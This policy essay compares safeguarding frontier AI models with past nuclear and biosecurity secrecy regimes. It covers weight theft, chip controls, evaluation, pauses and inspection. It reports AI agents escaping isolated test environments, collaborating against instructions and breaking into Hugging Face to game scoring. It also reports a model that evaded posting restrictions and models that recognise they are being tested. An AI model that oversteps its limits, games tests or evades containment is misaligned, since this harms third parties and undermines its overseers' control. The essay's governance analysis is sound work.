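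Governments regulated all of this but contained little of it. Encryption code, for example, spread abroad despite years of controls. Vermeer observes that failures to protect nuclear secrets were irreversible. Because of the experience with encryption, he warns policymakers against relying heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights.

Secrecy worked better when few people had the information and all of them wanted to keep it secret, as when physicists withheld the graphite measurement in 1940 and a team withheld a toxin sequence in 2013. A frontier model in internal use is more like these cases than like encryption code, which its developers wanted everyone to have. The company may hold only a limited number of copies, and it loses money if a competitor gets one.

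Weights are also much bigger than earlier secrets. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, several hundred million times the size of the polio genome. Copying the file over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over six hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic from its servers to one megabit per second, stealing the file would take more than eight months. That connection could still carry about 30,000 tokens (word fragments of roughly four characters) per second, enough for about 300 AI agents each writing 100 tokens per second.

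Thiergart and colleagues build on this idea by proposing to keep the weights in isolated "enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit should prevent a theft over the network even if every other defense fails. Larger amounts of data would have to travel on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

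Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The limits would disrupt work sooner at a company with thousands of AI agents doing research than at one whose staff occasionally ask the model a question.

People can use a model without ever seeing its weights, which may help containment more than the weights' size does. A physicist, by contrast, has to learn a secret formula to use it and can then repeat it to anyone. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require full read access, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that returns answers but resists copying. Some of its experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights themselves to the low tens. Several hundred employees could then work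 with the model, but very few of them would be able to steal it.

These measures don't help a company that hasn't adopted them. Tschirhart and Stockton point out that copying the files is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access, and 2.8 terabytes fits on a portable drive. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their time. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral, which had both already given copies to outsiders.

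The strongest protections will also take years to build. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate the fifth level within six months of deciding to. That is too slow for a company that has just learned its model is dangerous, unless it started preparing long before.

A model that only staff use is easier to contain in one respect, because it can run on a network with no outside connection, as Thiergart and colleagues propose. A model that serves the public has to be online, and RAND concluded that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practices. The company would have to accept the inconvenience of an isolated network, including research agents that can't look anything up on the live internet.

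A company's ideas are harder to guard than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, explains that a new training technique exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of the most valuable techniques are simple enough to overhear at a party. One small leak occurred in early 2023, when a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology, according to *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (ITPro, 2024). The company told its staff and board that April but not the public.

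The objection about copying is therefore much stronger for published models and research ideas than for weights that a company keeps to itself, although the company cannot undo even one successful theft of those weights.

### Chips in place of uranium

Governments could track computing power, which is the usual answer to Vermeer's objection that AI has no material to track. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that AI chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments control that they lack over data or algorithms. Hatz also reports Baker's view that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with a nuclear one if inspectors focused on chips. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

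How well chips can play uranium's role as a point of control depends on the activity. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and few organizations can assemble that much computing power unnoticed.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. The best AI chips each hold a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so roughly ten could hold a 2.8-terabyte model, with a few more for working space. A criminal group could probably buy or rent that many. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The Nth Country physicists, by contrast, would have needed a reactor and processing plants to turn their design into a bomb.

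Controls on chips also weaken with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a country with an eighth of the chips needed to train today's best model could train an equally capable one two years from now. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, still needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of enriched uranium, no matter how much physicists learn.

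The evidence from China fits this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of better methods, including distillation. However, DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for the final training run excluded earlier experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. American chip controls did not stop Moonshot from training Kimi K3 in 2026 either, though they may have made it slower or more expensive.

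Vermeer expects that governments can probably always find some physical asset to regulate, but that such regulation will not work if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers. Controlling access to chips temporarily limits who can train a frontier model but does little to limit who can run a stolen one.

Computing power is more useful for governing internal use. A company that wants AI to do its research needs to run thousands of copies at once, in data centers too big to hide. Officials could tell from the data centers which companies to question, but not what the models were doing. California's law already uses computing power to decide which developers it covers.

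### What a thief gets

Countries that obtained nuclear secrets still had years of work ahead, because the documents did not supply the tacit knowledge or the materials to build a bomb. Similarly, someone with a pathogen's genome sequence still needs DNA, equipment and laboratory experience.

Model weights are different because they already contain the results of the developer's data, methods and computing power. RAND lists only two other things a thief would need to run the model, which are computing power and the architecture (the structure that the weights fit into). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen file gives "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can also retrain the model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can remove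 the guardrails from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The same would apply to a stolen copy.

Stolen research ideas are more like stolen bomb plans, because a rival with a secret training recipe still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. A terrorist group would therefore presumably prefer to steal model weights. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some ideas are worth more to a capable rival than any single model, because the rival can apply them to every later model, whereas stolen weights begin to go out of date immediately.

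Someone who stole an AI model would need little more than an internet connection to use it to attack computer networks. A biological attack would still require materials and skilled laboratory work, although a good model might help with some of the skill. DNA screening would therefore remain useful after a theft, but most cyberattacks have no comparable checkpoint.

Model weights are probably easier to guard than a bomb design or a genome, but losing them would be worse. Thieves could skip most of the years of work that used to follow a theft, which is the strongest reason to worry more about AI models than about earlier secrets.

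### How long a secret stays useful

Even perfect security would not keep a model's abilities rare for long, because other developers would build models with similar abilities. The best evidence is how closely open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run, follow closed ones. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, estimated in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

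Some observers thought Kimi K3 had closed most of the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the expected American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. But a good average score doesn't mean a model is equally good at dangerous tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. According to Semafor, UK AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind in this area in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a gap of six to seven months in October.

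A few months is much less time than nuclear secrecy probably gained in its better cases, but it could still be worthwhile if someone uses it. When Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations in April 2026, security companies could look for weaknesses in software before most attackers had a comparable tool. Six months is long enough to repair a good deal of software, but usually too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

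Keeping a model internal probably lengthens the delay, because rivals can't distill a model they can't query. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of using large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Tschirhart and Stockton add that researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by querying it. Outsiders can't use either method on a model that only the company's own staff can use.

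The published estimates may also understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because CAISI compared models that the public could use and the companies have stronger, unreleased ones. The lag behind those models must be longer, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

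## Do AI models pose dangers that other information does not?

Easy copying and private ownership affect how well anyone can guard a model. The remaining objections to the older precedents are about the model itself, namely that it has too many uses to restrict, that nobody knows in advance what it will be able to do, that its developer profits from using it, and that it can act on its own.

### One model for many jobs

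A hydrogen bomb design has almost no civilian use, so keeping it secret costs the economy very little. A frontier model that can attack computer networks can also write ordinary software, and most of its users want it only for that.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives this breadth as the first of three reasons to reject nuclear rules as a model for AI. It also argues that AI has no scarce input like plutonium, and that its strategic value rises gradually. A mediocre AI model doesn't change a country's position in the world the way even one old nuclear bomb does. The article grants that a model might give unskilled people dangerous knowledge, but points out that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build terrible weapons, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons. This comparison is less convincing because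 a model, unlike a physicist, can be copied in minutes.

The article favors relying on the institutions that already govern each use of AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, and on standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications. This approach suits a model that decides on loans, but it does little about a company that uses one model to build the next, because no existing agency oversees that activity.

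Like AI models, synthetic DNA is general-purpose, and suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences without restricting the rest. Nuclear secrecy also became workable only as officials declassified the less dangerous subjects and kept controls on the more dangerous ones.

AI companies already try to control dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for these capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected security organizations.

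Filters are part of the software around a model, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. Filters also block some harmless work, as Anthropic found when it tightened the ones on Fable 5. And a company's own staff sometimes need the abilities that filters block, for instance to measure how dangerous a model is.

Frontier models are general-purpose, which is a good argument against making every one of them secret from the moment training ends. But it gives little reason not to restrict particular capabilities or uses, such as using a model to do AI research.

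### Finding out what a model can do

The Atomic Energy Act lists the subjects it covers in three lines, and a DNA supplier can check an order against a list of dangerous sequences. But an AI company usually has to train a model and test it to learn what it can do, and sometimes the tests are inconclusive.

In August 2026 OpenAI tested whether Astra, a model it had not yet released, could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended computer systems when given only a broad goal. The company concluded that it could not rule out this ability, which would put Astra at the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

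Tests can also miss a problem completely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When some staff began using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's chat system, but it got around the restrictions and published them on a public website. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and later restored limited access.

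Outside testers have similar trouble. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, the score depended heavily on how METR treated some of the results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, discusses two further difficulties: a fixed test may not resemble real use, and a model may recognize that it is being tested.

US biology policy faced a similar problem. In 2026 the government stopped relying on a list of pathogens and began asking what outcomes experts would expect from an experiment, and it required the work to stop if the results turned out worse. OpenAI's framework likewise describes dangerous abilities instead of listing dangerous models. The company also considered its doubt about Astra sufficient reason to tighten security, much as the Energy Department presumes that new weapons information is secret until an official has assessed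 it. A rule can work without a precise definition of danger if it is clear about what to do in case of doubt.

Outcomes are harder to predict in AI than in biology, though. A virologist who makes a virus more contagious was usually studying contagion, even if the result is a surprise, whereas a company that trains a model to program better makes it better at hacking as a side effect. The test in the biology policy is whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", and by that standard nearly every frontier training run would need outside review. Perhaps every run should be reviewed, but then the threshold would not separate safe work from dangerous work.

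OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Because the company would have to show why each run was safe enough, nobody would first have to decide which runs were dangerous. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

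It is even less clear when a pause should end. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, an August 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes a literature search that found no numerical criteria or solid framework for deciding when a company can resume work with a paused model. The usual condition is that the risk has fallen to an "acceptable level", which does not specify what is acceptable. RAND's five security levels are the main exception, but they cover only the protection of model weights. In biology, the scientists whose tuberculosis projects NIH suspended in 2025 have faced the same difficulty.

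This objection is largely correct about lists. A regulator can't screen a new model the way a supplier screens DNA, because the model's dangerous abilities are unknown until somebody finds them. But officials in biology kept regulating after they ran into the limits of their list, so this difficulty doesn't justify leaving internal use unregulated, though it does mean that one assessment before internal use begins is not enough.

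### When the developer's own use is the danger

Most rules on dangerous information try to keep it from outsiders and rely on authorized people to use it well. A cleared weapons designer could use whatever secrets the job required, and clearance did not depend on whether the job was a good idea. Similarly, export law in June 2026 left Anthropic's American employees free to use Mythos 5 for anything they liked. Research review is the exception, because reviewers ask whether a scientist should do the experiment at all.

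That question is harder to put to an AI company, because so much of its other work depends on the answer. Claude now makes more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions and leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains the second figure. Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into categories. Claude then studied how much AI contributed to each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

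"Leading" means roughly that Claude does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. One level down, Claude collaborates with people. Over 90% of the work was at these two levels, and none was fully autonomous.

A ban on all internal use would stop much of the company's research. Delaying one new model would disrupt research far less, because staff would still have the previous one, as Anthropic's foreign employees did in June. Staff would go without only the new model's improvements over the previous one. Those improvements could still be large, given how fast Claude's share of the research grew in 2026, although changes in how people used Claude may account for some of that growth.

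OpenAI's experience is better evidence of the burden a pause places on a company, because OpenAI actually paused. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The paper describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone took extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what was needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI still released new models that autumn, so a company can evidently survive a pause of this length, at least when it chooses the timing.

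It is less clear that a company would accept a longer delay while its rivals carried on. Research reviewers can block an experiment because the government is paying for it, but AI companies mostly spend their own money. A university that loses one grant keeps its other projects, while an AI company that can't use its best model may fall behind on everything it does.

OpenAI's framework treats AI self-improvement as a risk to measure. In November the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in this category, according to EconoTimes. The 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical". A "High" rating restricts release, although AI that speeds up AI research would matter most inside the company.

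This difference is more convincing than the ones based on AI's general purpose or uncertain thresholds. Congress could adopt the question that research reviewers ask, but it would need to pass a statute because it has no grant to withhold from AI companies. It would also need reviewers who could withstand pressure from a company for which each week of delay is expensive.

### Models that act

An AI model can act on its own, while a stolen bomb design does nothing until someone builds the bomb. Computer worms have also acted without a user for decades, copying themselves from machine to machine, but they follow instructions their writers chose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents chose a target that nobody had given them.

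During an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

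Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the test had flaws that its designers had not noticed. The agents still looked for a way to get a passing score, divided up the work, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, though at least one refused.

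OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model, which the company did not intend to release, was mainly responsible for the incident. No customer was involved, and a safety check on release day would never have examined the model. It was running with weaker safeguards than the company's public products because the test was meant to measure its abilities.

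OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day.

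OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It locked away the weights of the model responsible and delayed its largest training runs. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended automated monitoring to many more of them. Staff are expected to stop the work if the monitors raise a top-priority alarm that they can't show to be false within 30 minutes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), by November the company could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stopped if the halting system failed. OpenAI did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

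Rules for people who handle secrets partly address the problem of autonomy. Because an authorized insider might turn out to be dangerous, the rules limit each person's access to what the job requires and keep records of it. A company can treat an AI agent the same way. But nuclear secrecy law also relies heavily on the threat of punishment. That threat has no obvious equivalent for an agent, which has no career to lose and can't go to prison, so the law can punish only the company.

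Companies also have to supervise AI agents on a larger scale than Los Alamos had to supervise its scientists, whom a security officer could know by name. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and that an automated system blocked about 0.002% of them, or over 20,000 actions. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and around 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

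The closest precedents here are rules for things that can escape. A pathogen can get out of a laboratory without being stolen, so biosafety rules require barriers, drills and inspections even where everyone is honest. Stix and colleagues gave the most attention to pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides because, like AI, these can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. Unlike a virus, however, an AI model can study the safeguards that contain it and share what it learns with 1,200 others.

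Autonomy distinguishes AI models from other dangerous information, and none of the information regimes had to deal with it. It also undermines the claim that an AI model is just information. A running model needs containment as well as secrecy, and governments have required containment of dangerous biological materials for decades.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Most of these precedents protect the public by restricting access, but one of the main complaints about AI companies' internal use of their models is that the public is already excluded. If a government made AI laboratories as secret as weapons laboratories, it could make theft harder but also weaken accountability. Secrecy weakened accountability in 1949, when Americans could not read the scientific advice against building the hydrogen bomb.

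*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues for openness. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on February 24, and four months later the public still had no access. According to the essay, a model can do research that shapes its successors during such a gap, while voters and officials have little idea what AI can do. If the model has harmful goals, or serves a few people at everyone else's expense, testing a later model for safety before its public release may come too late. Letting the public use models early spreads power more widely and gives outside safety researchers better systems to study.

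The essay therefore tentatively recommends that nobody delay a release without also slowing development and internal use. For models nearly able to automate AI research, it suggests releasing the model to the public before the company uses it for research, the reverse of the usual order. It accepts that holding models back probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a release lets competitors use the model for their own research or train on its answers. These are serious drawbacks for a model that could help with a biological attack, because a public release would also make it available to attackers. The argument is more persuasive for models whose main danger is what their developer might do with them.

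Companies can inform the public without releasing a model. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to publish the details so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a technical report but gave no date. The report appeared on August 26, five weeks after the company admitted its involvement. Delangue could make his request because his company was the victim. The same agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, and if they had stopped there, outsiders might never have heard about it.

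Confidential inspection is the other main option. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing. Stix and colleagues want AI companies to give selected officials and cleared staff a description of each model's abilities and safeguards before using it internally. They suggest companies might get help with energy supplies and security in return.

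Voluntary versions of this already exist. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public one that included only the private facts the companies had approved. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone released a model.

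Two of the companies are going further. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would send assessors to work on site, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. These evaluators will check safety practices and report incidents.

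The July investigation shows what invited inspectors can do and how they depend on their host. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read records that no outsider could have demanded, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their choices in drafting and editing.

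That candor is to their credit, but it is also a good argument for giving inspectors legal powers. When an airliner crashes in the United States, federal investigators don't need the airline's permission to publish their findings. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log incidents of AI misbehavior and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. Such a duty would matter most at companies that never invite outside researchers to investigate.

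Each inspector with deep access is another target for spies, and background checks are slow. Cryptography may reduce how much inspectors and companies have to reveal to each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes confidential methods of testing, including a biosecurity test whose secure computation took just over a minute. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that, in one such arrangement, Google could not see the evaluator's questions. They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments. It might also help in testing models for nuclear knowledge, because experts can't share those questions with a company's uncleared staff.

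Official inspectors could also keep too much from the public. California receives confidential summaries of companies' internal risks, but its residents can't tell from them whether anything is wrong. If only the executive branch sees inside AI companies, the public has to trust it. Stix and colleagues' fear of hidden power applies to a government too, since the executive branch might want the most powerful models for itself.

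The conflict becomes smaller if the law distinguishes secrets that would help an attacker from facts about how a company behaves. The secrets include weights, training methods and unrepaired security flaws, and inspectors should see what they need of them under strict conditions. The facts about behavior include the number of serious incidents, the share of research that AI leads and the results of outside reviews. Anthropic published several figures of this kind in September, and it is hard to see how a thief could use them. The annual public report under the 2026 biology policy, which can omit sensitive details, follows a similar principle. A company might object that even general figures help its competitors. That is sometimes true, but the harm seems small compared with the benefit of informing the public about a risk it bears.

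### Rules that take years

Congress took eight years to replace the first Atomic Energy Act. The government also took eight years after the Fink report to require reviews of dual-use research, and it left its first DNA screening guidance in place for thirteen years. Even the 2026 biology policy, which was urgent, came out more than ten months late.

Suppose an agency had sent a rule on AI-led research for review in February 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of the research at Anthropic. Review usually takes seven months or more, so the rule could have taken effect in September at the earliest. By then, Claude's share was about 26%.

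Companies can move much faster. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and by August 18 it had extended monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools. But a company can relax its own rules just as quickly. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed that officials can also act within hours, though without published standards and with little chance for anyone to challenge their actions beforehand.

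Incident-reporting deadlines don't solve the problem either. In July the agents went from their first messages to the attack on Hugging Face in about three days. New York will require a report within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, so officials might not learn of a similar attack until it is over. Courts are even slower. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments. The state wants a court to order better safeguards, but OpenAI had already replaced many of the old ones.

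Controls that have to work in minutes must therefore run inside the company, and the law should ensure that they exist and that someone independent has tested them. The law can also tie duties to events instead of dates. The biology policy does this by requiring scientists to stop as soon as an experiment turns dangerous, and OpenAI's proposal would do it by requiring safety documents before a training run continues. If a company had to reassess a model whenever it substantially retrained the model or gave it new permissions, reviews would become more frequent as development sped up, without anyone amending the statute.

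The technical standards would still need revision, probably several times a year. NIST already has a similar job in DNA screening, with no guarantee of funding. Evaluating AI models would take more staff and computing power than checking a list.
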